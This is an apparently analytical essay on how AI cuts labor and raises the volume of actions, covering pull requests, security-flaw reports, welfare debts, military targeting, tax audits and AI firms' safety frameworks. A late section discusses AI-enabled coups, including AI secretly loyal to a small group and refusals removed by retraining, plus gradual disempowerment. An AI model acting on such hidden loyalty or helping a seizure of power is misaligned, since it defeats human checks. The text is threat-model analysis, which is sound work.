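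Users can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number has risen since mid-2025, steeply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but the new apps' total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The counts also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may be worth its cost even with only ten users.

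### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

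Not all of that increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with coworkers' output in the same months, they attributed a rise of about 46 percent to AI, and some of their other methods gave lower estimates. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

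Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. By the study's percentages, people commented on about 39 of every 100 pull requests before the increase and about 65 of the corresponding 310 afterward, so careful review did grow. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. AI reviewers covered most of the gap. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though defects can stay hidden for longer than the study lasted.

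The order makes this study weak evidence of what firms choose freely, though it is better evidence of how much programmers can produce with AI. Without the order, some teams might have spent the saved time on testing or managed with fewer people, but these engineers had an output target to meet. The company also set no limit on AI spending, so developers had little reason to stop when another pull request cost more than it was worth. Spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Pull requests barely changed when the order came and grew as each developer used AI more, so the order didn't raise output by itself, but it did prompt much of the adoption.

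### Twice as many recorded security flaws

Security researchers list publicly known software flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. It gained 48,196 entries in 2025, or 132 a day, according to Cisco Talos. By November 9, 2026, it had gained 93,450 more that year, or about 300 a day, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws.

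AI is probably a major cause of the rise in published software flaws, but nobody has measured its share. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 flaws for 2026, which the actual count has since passed. The forecasters attributed the rise to both AI and changes in how people report flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, which would be about 3 percent of those published in the first half of the year. The true number is probably higher, because people who find flaws don't have to say they used AI.

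Attackers use few of these flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period. If that share stayed constant, the number of flaws attackers use would still grow with the total, from about 675 of 48,196 to about 1,300 of 93,450.

The share was 1.9 percent a year earlier, though. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws grew by 10 percent over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent. Many of the added flaws may be of little use to attackers. Attackers may also have a labor bottleneck, since someone has to turn a published flaw into a working attack and choose victims. If so, AI could remove that limit too, and the share could rise again.

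### Why finding outruns fixing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which the company and about 50 partners use its Claude models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The maintainers of these programs are often volunteers.

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws as of November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, most of them without that outside check, and maintainers had patched 629. VulnCheck counts only 217 as fixed. The German technology site KIberblick explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that this is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. By either count, maintainers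 had fixed no more than one in eight of the reported flaws.

The backlog of flaws reported but not patched grew from 1,499 on May 22 to 4,458 in November. A post on a security mailing list, Openwall (2026), quotes the dashboard's figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 150 a week and maintainers patched about 23. Not all of the unpatched flaws are dangerous. Some are duplicates of flaws that others had already found, and KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

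Finding flaws scales faster than fixing them because a company can run many copies of a model on thousands of programs at once, and a wrong guess wastes only some computing time. A fix has to go through the few people who know the program. They must reproduce the flaw, change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, and publish a new version, which users then have to install. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

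In this made-up example, AI finds 500 possible flaws a week. Reviewers can check 100 of them, of which 90 are real, and maintainers can fix 30. The table shows the results after 50 weeks, and how they change if the rate of finding, checking or fixing doubles.

| | Starting rates | Finding doubles | Checking doubles | Fixing doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
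| Waiting for a check | 20,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Confirmed but not fixed | 3,000 | 3,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| Fixed | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Maintainers will fix more flaws only if they can fix each one faster. Better checking of reports would still help if it let them start with the most dangerous flaws, but confirming reports without ranking them by danger wouldn't.

More reports can even reduce the number of fixes. If each fix takes 10 hours, the maintainers in this example have 300 hours a week. If they receive 100 unchecked reports and spend an hour on each, they will have time for only 20 fixes instead of 30. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a service that offers projects reports no person has reviewed. Maintainers who sign up have to check the reports themselves, but some may prefer this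 because they hear about serious flaws sooner. Developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, according to VulnCheck. They confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. The project has since restricted how people can submit reports of lesser flaws.

Paid staff working on their own product can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox after searching it with Anthropic's Mythos model. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanner patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to firms repairing their own code. Well-prepared reports may help volunteers too. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. That is about eight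 reports per project, close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports from one sender doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But the sample is small, and these projects may be less busy than the ones Anthropic searches.

### New kinds of work or more of the same

Companies put off rewriting old programs when programmers are scarce. A version in a newer language might be safer and easier to change, but the old program still runs, and customers would see little difference at first. If AI makes a rewrite cheap, managers may approve one that they would never have staffed before. If they had wanted it for years, the approval would reflect pent-up demand. Otherwise, it would be a response to the lower cost.

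At the company He and colleagues studied, AI helped least with old code. Adopting it raised a developer's output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. The figure for older projects covers changes to existing programs, not rewrites. A rewrite may suit AI better, because programmers can check that the old and new versions give the same results. They would still have to decide which of the old program's quirks users depend on.

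Most of the other evidence points to more of the same work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a comparison between programming languages that GitHub's autocomplete tool supported and languages it didn't. Work that refined existing features grew by 39.1 percent, while work that added new capabilities grew by 26.5 percent. The data end in 2022, before agents could take on a whole task. At He's company, pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier number overall, 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes. Most of the new features were presumably additions to products the company already sold.

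Some evidence suggests that people who use AI take on work that is new to them. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who used more AI were more likely to try software libraries they had never used before, which suggests they were moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. Managers at He's company, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86 percent after adopting AI.

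Anthropic's search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source programs is a clearer case of a project that would have been hard to staff without AI. Experts had long looked for flaws in important software, but AI let one company search far more programs. The project doesn't show that ordinary customers would have paid for the search, because Anthropic offered it free and had its own reasons to demonstrate what its models could do.

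## What the cases share and where they differ

In the table below, measured figures come from outside counts or working records, planned ones are forecasts or targets, and claimed ones are an organization's own statements that outsiders haven't been able to check.

| Case | What limited action before | Volume before and after | What else changed | Who bore the cost of errors | Next bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
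| Welfare debts, Australia | Officers to investigate | 20,000 checks a year (measured), then 783,000 (planned); about 100,000 people a year with unlawful debts (measured) | Averages replaced pay records | Recipients, later the government | None before the government stopped |
| Debt lawsuits, US | Lawyers and clerks | Under 1.7 million in 1993, about 4 million in 2013 (measured) | Employees signed statements unread | Defendants | Sworn statements, then courts |
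| Sanctions list, US | Staff to compare names | 912 parties in 2000, 9,421 in 2021 (measured) | More laws authorized sanctions | Banks and their customers | Bank staff to review alerts |
| Suspicious activity reports, US | Bank staff | Under 700,000 in 2004, 4.8 million in 2025 (measured) | More kinds of firm had to report | Banks and their customers | Investigators to read them |
| License plate searches, US | Officers to follow cars | No earlier count; 12 million in 11 months (measured) | Searches over minor matters | Drivers | None clear |
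| Israeli strikes in Gaza | Analysts to find targets | 136 targets a day in 2021, 429 in 2023 (claimed) | Looser limits on civilian deaths, weaker proof | Civilians | Guided bombs |
| US targeting with Maven | Staff to gather intelligence | One team: 55 targets processed a day (claimed), then 5,000 (planned) | Lower-ranking commanders could approve force | Civilians | Ammunition, worthwhile targets |
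| Code at one company | Programmers | 21 pull requests per developer a month, then 44 (measured) | AI reviewed more of the code | The company and its users | Human reviewers |
| Published security flaws | Experts to search code | 132 a day in 2025, about 300 in 2026 (measured) | Attackers used a smaller share | Maintainers and users | Maintainers to fix them |

The measured increases range from about twofold to tenfold, and the two largest took 21 years. The much larger increases, 39-fold in Australia and 91-fold for the Army team, are only planned. Planned figures also tend to cover an early stage of the work, such as assessments or targets processed, and much of the gain disappears by the later stages. Anyone relying on an agency's announcements would therefore expect too much growth.

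### When volume rose most

Pent-up demand produced some of the sharpest increases, as with Australia's unreviewed income discrepancies and Israel's strikes on junior militants. License plate searches grew instead because each one came to take little time. Some officers ran nationwide searches for a car over a noise complaint, though police probably had no backlog of noise complaints they wanted to investigate this way. Such growth is harder to foresee because there is no backlog to count beforehand.

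An organization also has less reason to stop when its mistakes harm other people rather than itself, as they did with welfare recipients, debt defendants and civilians in Gaza. Banks fit this pattern only loosely, because they pay for their own reports but the government decides how much reporting is enough. The software company is an exception, since it doubled its output even though it had to repair its own faulty code. Having to fix its own errors evidently doesn't prevent an organization from growing, but it may make it more careful, since the share of changes the company reversed did not rise.

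Counting actions encourages organizations to take more of them, because the count rises whether or not the extra actions are worthwhile. Israeli officers described superiors shouting for more targets, and the company's engineers had orders to double their pull requests. Police searches are also an exception here, since there is no sign that departments set quotas for them. Israel's 2021 campaign is the opposite kind of exception, since the military advertised how many targets it could find but struck fewer per day than in 2012.

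Weak means of appeal seem to help volume grow, but a right to appeal doesn't stop the growth by itself. Most Americans sued over a debt never respond. Australia's welfare department kept averaging incomes even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected the practice. Maintainers of open-source software have more power to refuse, because they can reject a report or restrict who may send one, yet published flaws still more than doubled. The sender loses very little when a report is rejected, whereas an unlawful automated call can cost a debt collector $500. Appeals probably limit volume only if losing one is expensive for the organization.

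Nine cases are too few to rank these conditions, especially since several often occur together. Pent-up demand seems the most useful for predicting a sudden jump. The others probably have more influence on how weak a justification an organization will accept.

### Call centers

Companies may respond differently when they would rather not do the task at all. For example, customers decide whether to call about a wrong bill, and the company doesn't want more of these calls. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a "lump of calls to answer". It estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. If the number of calls stays the same, answering them with AI saves labor.

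Call center employment worldwide has fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. It fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out. They then stalled or declined while the others kept growing, so a general downturn is an unlikely explanation. Moving jobs abroad wouldn't by itself reduce the worldwide total either. Companies also describe their plans in terms of savings. The call center operator TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said AI could reduce support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

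Still, 5.3 percent is a small fall, and the number of workers doesn't measure the number of calls. If AI answers immediately, people who used to give up while on hold may call more often. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing employment in the Philippines is still growing and reached about 1.9 million in 2025, though that figure includes other office and technology work. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade labor across countries by reducing language barriers. AI could therefore move calls to the Philippines while reducing the number of workers needed worldwide.

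American customer service employment fell from 2.92 million in 2019 to 2.73 million in 2024, according to official figures cited in the LessWrong essay, and about two-thirds of the drop came in the final year. Call centers are therefore a plausible case of labor saved, but confirming this would require a count of calls.

Similar voice software can have the opposite effect when the company places the calls. The Chinese lender's AI kept calling small debtors for nearly a year because the lender, not the borrower, decided how often to call. Whether an organization starts an action or only responds to requests may therefore predict growth better than the technology it uses.

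### Who gets audited

Differences in cost can also change whom an organization acts on, even when it acts less often overall. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts most audits by letter, asking for documents that support a claim. For complicated returns, it sends a trained agent to examine the accounts in person. It closed about 626,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2022, 85 percent by mail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*.

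Many of the letters concern the earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low-income workers. According to the Tax Policy Center's *How do IRS audits affect low-income families?*, in 2022 the IRS audited 0.9 percent of returns claiming the credit, compared with 0.2 percent of all individual returns. It did 99 percent of the credit audits by mail. The IRS has said a credit audit takes five hours on average. Its officials told GAO that audits of lower-income people also change the tax owed more often.

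The IRS answered critics by pointing out that it had audited people with incomes above $1 million at much higher rates in 2013 to 2015. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that among people with incomes up to $1 million in 2014, the lowest earners had a higher audit rate than everyone except those near the top of that range. This is compatible with the IRS's response, which was about incomes above $1 million.

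Black and colleagues used IRS records that included about 72,000 randomly chosen audits. Because these audits were random, they show who underreports in the whole population, not only among people the agency already suspected. Underreporting became more common as income rose, and the average amount was largest in the top tenth of earners. The researchers then tested how different prediction models would choose the same number of audits. Flexible models that predicted whether a return contained an error mostly selected people with lower and middle incomes, whose errors are easier to predict. Models that predicted how much tax was missing selected more high earners and found about $10 billion, compared with $3.6 billion for the models that predicted errors.

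That advantage disappeared once the study accounted for labor costs. An audit in the top tenth cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. When the models had a fixed budget of $125 million and chose audits by return per dollar, they all selected low-income taxpayers almost exclusively.

Letters bring in money partly because the IRS rules against people who don't reply. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of the credit in which the IRS ruled against as many as 75 percent of people because they didn't reply, sent too little information or never received the letter. Some of them presumably weren't entitled to the credit, but an unanswered letter doesn't show which ones. Australia's welfare debts had the same problem. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* compared audited taxpayers with similar people who weren't audited. In later years, the audited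 group was less likely to claim the credit or even to file a tax return.

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which audits raise the most. They found that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth by income raised more than $12, while a dollar spent on the lower half raised $5. However, they studied in-person audits, according to NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*, and counted the extra tax people paid in later years, which was at least three times what the audit itself recovered. Black and colleagues included mail audits and left out later effects. An agency that has to show results within a year will therefore prefer mail audits, even if in-person audits of rich taxpayers raise more in the long run.

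The same research suggests that an organization's next case is not necessarily weaker than the ones it has already handled. After the IRS cut audits by 40 percent between tax years 2010 and 2014, Boning and colleagues estimated that the marginal audits brought in about as much as the average one and cost less.

Cheap audits also affect some racial groups more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS, which doesn't know taxpayers' race, audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, the paper traces much of the gap to the decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Looking for all unpaid tax would mean more audits of business income, which cost more but find more unpaid tax. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities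 in IRS Audits* adds that IRS staff may lack the skills for such audits. Black taxpayers file 21 percent of the returns that claim the credit without business income, but 11 percent of those with it.

Recent staff cuts have weakened the skilled work further. According to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarizes a Treasury inspector general's report, the number of audit and collection employees fell from 27,217 to 19,612 in a year. The additional tax the IRS proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025. The amount proposed after mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in 2025, back to roughly its 2023 level. New audits of partnerships, which are often complicated, fell from 6,709 to 1,589 over the two years, though reorganization and training delays had begun to reduce them before the layoffs.

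IRS audit revenue fell by 35 percent in 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. But revenue from collecting known debts was 17 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, largely because the IRS had restarted automated notices, as the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports. Software can send a reminder about a known debt far more easily than it can find hidden income.

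AI could change the mix of audits in either direction. If the IRS uses it mainly to write letters and check replies, low-income taxpayers will probably receive more of them. If AI can help examine a partnership's accounts, it could save the most labor on the audits that now cost the most.

### More monitoring without less harm

Rich taxpayers and large companies can also change their behavior when an agency improves its methods. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that watches a firm for harmful conduct. When the regulator catches the firm and fines it, up to a legal limit, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator has to detect it again. Depending on how good the monitoring is, the firm obeys from the start, stops after the regulator first recognizes the harm, or keeps redesigning.

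In a simplified example with invented numbers, a harmful practice earns a firm $1 million a month, each fine is $1 million, and each redesign costs $2 million and takes no time. Another version is worth making only if the regulator takes more than three months to recognize it, because the new version must earn more than $3 million to cover the redesign and the fine.

| Time until recognition | What the firm does | Cases in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
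|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Keeps redesigning | 1 | 12 |
| 4 months | Keeps redesigning | 3 | 12 |
| 2 months | Stops after the first case | 1 | 2 |
| Half a month | Obeys from the start | 0 | 0 |

If AI cuts the time to recognition from 12 months to four, the regulator handles three times as many cases, but the public suffers just as much harm. The investment in AI reduces harm only once recognition takes less than three months. If the firm then uses AI too, and its redesigns cost $500,000 instead of $2 million, another version pays for itself after a month and a half, so a regulator that needs two months is no longer fast enough.

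Human review can make the problem worse. If the regulator's staff can examine 100 alerts a week and half are real, they confirm 50 violations. A more sensitive system might produce many more alerts, but if only a fifth are real, the same staff would confirm 20. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that when review capacity is scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as how much the system detects.

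The companion article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* suggests that the same thing happens with phishing, robocalls and investment scams. Sanctions may be another example, since a listed company can sometimes trade under a new name, which the Treasury then has to find and list. The model doesn't describe the Australian welfare case well, because most recipients weren't breaking any rule they could learn to evade.

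The sharp threshold may also be too pessimistic. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn how a regulator updates its rules. Ordinary updates triggered more interventions and didn't reliably reduce conduct close to the legal limit, but they slightly reduced harm to consumers. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced that harm more. Both papers are theoretical, and no one seems to have measured where the threshold lies for a real agency.

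### Cases chosen because volume rose

The cases in the table are a biased sample of what happens when organizations automate. Most of them attracted attention because volume rose, and several are well documented only because the results were bad enough to prompt an inquiry or a lawsuit, or to make soldiers willing to talk. An agency that bought software, handled the same number of files and left vacancies unfilled would probably attract little attention. The increases are therefore a poor guide to the average effect of automation and risky to use in forecasts. The exceptions come from the same sample, so they can show that growth is possible without a given condition, but not how often that happens.

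Causation is just as hard to establish, because the rules often changed along with the software. An organization that wants to act more often is also more likely to buy software that lets it, so volume might have risen somewhat without the software, through hiring or looser rules.

Sometimes there may be no correct way to divide the credit for growth between software and looser rules. Suppose an office completes 100 checks a month. Looser rules alone would raise that to 300, software alone to 150, and the two together to 3,000. Most of the growth depends on having both, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage the software caused.

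A better study would start with a list of every agency that bought a particular kind of software, including those where nothing dramatic followed. Researchers could compare the change in each agency's volume after installation with the change over the same period at agencies still waiting for the software, and record changes in rules, budgets and staff. They would need to count cases at every stage, from the first alert to the final outcome, because growth in alerts may produce few additional debts or arrests. They could also examine a random sample of cases by hand, including some the software didn't flag, as the IRS does with its random audits. That would show whether the added cases were weaker and how many false positives went uncorrected.

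An experiment could separate the effects of the software from those of the rules. An agency with 40 similar offices could randomly give ten of them the software, ten a new rule of evidence, ten both and ten neither. Randomly lowering the standard of proof would be unethical when the result could be a false debt or a bombing, but an agency could safely test a stricter rule than its current one. It could also install the software in a random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting.

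## Whether AI risk forecasts should count on more use

AI companies usually assess the risks of a new model by testing what it can do. They may have it try to break into a protected computer network, or compare how well people plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with and without its help. Such tests don't show how many people will attempt these things once the model is available. If cheaper labor leads people to act more often, a forecast based only on capability could be far too low. But assuming tenfold growth in use in every case would also be wrong, because past growth has varied so much.

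### Attempts, success and damage

A simple formula for the expected harm in a year is

H = N × p × D

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals try to break into 1,000 small firms a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. An AI model then doubles the success rate and saves so much labor that the criminals make ten times as many attempts.

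| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | $10 million |
| Only the success rate rises | 1,000 | 4% | $20 million |
| Only attempts rise | 10,000 | 2% | $100 million |
| Both rise | 10,000 | 4% | $200 million |

If a model doubles each attack's chance of success and saves enough labor that attackers launch ten times as many attacks, harm rises twentyfold, but a capability test that measures success rates would show only the doubling. If the model saved the same labor without making any single attack more likely to succeed, harm would still rise tenfold, and the test would show no added danger.

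Even with these numbers, twentyfold is probably too high, because criminals who already attack the most promising firms would have to aim the added attempts at poorer or better-protected ones. If 2 percent of the 9,000 added attempts succeeded and each success did $200,000 of damage, they would add $36 million. Total harm would then be $56 million, less than six times the original figure.

When a single success would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average outcome. For N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each attempt to release a dangerous virus had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, ten attempts would carry a 1 percent risk of disaster and 100 attempts a 9.5 percent risk.

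The formula also applies to organizations that act within the law or believe they do. For a welfare agency, N is the number of people it checks, p is the share it wrongly bills, and D is the harm to each person wrongly billed.

### Who attacks, how often and whom

Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued early on, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that AI would increase the volume of attacks. They expected it to lower the cost of attacks by doing work that had required human labor and expertise. More people could then carry out a given attack, they could do it more often, and more victims would be worth targeting. One of their examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for a particular person. These messages work better than mass emails, but someone has to research each victim, so criminals had mostly saved them for valuable targets. Software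 that did the research would make ordinary people worth targeting too.

Eight years later, there is good evidence that attackers save labor with AI, but much less on how many more attacks they make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, describes an intrusion in which attackers used a model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. With people doing only the remaining 10 to 20 percent, the same attackers could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions, but nobody has shown that they did.

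The review concludes that AI's effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown, partly because better detection could also explain an increase in recorded attacks. According to the review, AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing but was probably less important than other causes for ransomware and data theft. One source nevertheless counted 87 percent more ransomware and other destructive attacks.

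The review also found no reports of AI carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help, and it predicted that full automation would remove the human bottleneck. Models have improved since the review came out in February. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement doesn't show how often criminals will use such a model.

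### How the companies' safety frameworks treat volume

The main AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's framework set capability levels and the precautions each one required. GovAI says such frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. What the frameworks leave out may therefore affect regulation too.

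OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to describing a labor bottleneck. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which OpenAI warns could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI likewise worries about more frequent terrorist attacks. But it assigns these levels mainly by testing a model's capabilities. The tests can show that a bottleneck could disappear, but they don't estimate how many attacks would follow.

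This matters in practice because OpenAI has already rated several models "High". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one, and the company has since rated Astra "Critical", a higher level. It would be useful to compare the number of attempted attacks before and after each release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, so the framework's treatment of volume may change.

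OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy new laws, does include estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm. Its numerical example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A thousand unconnected attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, though each would fall far below $1 billion. Australia's unlawful welfare debts were likewise large only in total.

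Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, comes closer to counting attempts. It defines its danger levels for misuse by the "additional expected harm" compared with a world without generative AI. To judge whether its precautions are adequate, Google may consider how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse models of similar capability. A low rate of past misuse can justify weaker precautions.

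Forecasting attacks from the record of past attempts is sensible if similar models have been available for some time. But the first model to reach a new level of capability has no such record, and older records come from a period when an attack took more labor. An absence of attempts in that period may mean only that attacks took too much work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This covers both their willingness to try and their chance of success, but it applies to each user or team rather than to the total risk. If a million people each became slightly more dangerous, the total risk could grow considerably even if no individual's risk changed significantly. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports on the danger that remains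 after its precautions. The policy doesn't list the number of expected attempts as a separate item these reports must contain, though they could include it under other relevant factors.

The companies give more weight to actual use when it is internal. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have access to sensitive assets, because such systems have more opportunities for sabotage. One of Google's levels depends on whether a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Companies can observe internal use directly, but before a release they can only guess how many outside users will attempt a crime.

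The number of attempts at misuse matters more when precautions are imperfect. If precautions make the chance of success almost zero, even many attempts will do little harm, which is a good reason to concentrate on capability. But attackers can keep trying to get around a precaution, and they can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them.

The larger gap in these frameworks is harm caused by ordinary customers. The frameworks deal mainly with malicious users, models that escape control, and harm on a huge scale, so they usually wouldn't cover a benefits agency that sends too many demands. Anthropic says it handles lesser risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, but a forecast based on its framework would probably still miss this kind of harm.

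### When an order needs fewer people

The number of future attempts is hardest to estimate for actions that have been rare because they needed many willing participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about illegal seizures of power, which have needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government afterward, all of whom can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need their consent. The group might also have AI that was secretly loyal to it, or be the only one with access to the most capable systems.

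Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people and each has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to 74 percent. Real people's choices are not independent, since one refusal can encourage others and leaders choose subordinates they trust. Still, the example shows how saving labor could matter even to a ruler who could easily afford the wages.

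*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires no plot. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI supplied most of the labor and tax revenue, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens' wishes. Elections and laws would remain, but citizens would have less of the economic power that helps them defend both.

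Past cases of automation give this argument mixed support. Maven seems to let the US Army select targets with far fewer people, so fewer are in a position to object. But a large staff was often a weak check. Australian officials received advice that income averaging was unlawful, but the program went ahead. When Google's employees objected to Project Maven, Google withdrew and Palantir took its place.

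Staff also matter as witnesses. Much of what outsiders know about Israel's Lavender system comes from soldiers who talked about it. Their accounts didn't stop the strikes, but a more automated system would leave fewer people able to describe what happened.

AI could also preserve the check if developers trained it to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. It might even refuse more consistently than frightened soldiers would. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, and no general can do the same to every soldier in an army. A seizure of power with AI's help has no close precedent, so the lack of past examples provides little reassurance and no basis for a precise estimate of the risk.

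### The case against expecting growth

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will affect society only as fast as organizations adopt it, and that they adopt it much more slowly than models improve. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and the delay gives courts, regulators and professions time to respond. On this view, a forecast that assumes mass use will immediately follow a new capability leaves out most of what determines the result.

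This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden growth everywhere, but it is weaker when the new tool fits into work an organization already does. Australia's welfare department went from a small pilot to 20,000 letters a week in less than two years. Individuals can adopt tools even faster. The *International AI Safety Report* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. Average adoption may also be a poor guide to harm, because those with the least to lose from mistakes, such as criminals who don't have to pass an audit, have the least reason to wait.

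Defenders gain labor too, and they don't always need to add as much as attackers do. If an email filter lets through 10 percent of 1,000 fraudulent messages, 100 reach their victims. If attackers send 10,000 and a better filter lets through 1 percent, 100 still get through. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most protection against misuse should come from such defenses, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Google also mentions automated defense and social adaptation as reasons not to require even tighter security for models that could help with cyberattacks.

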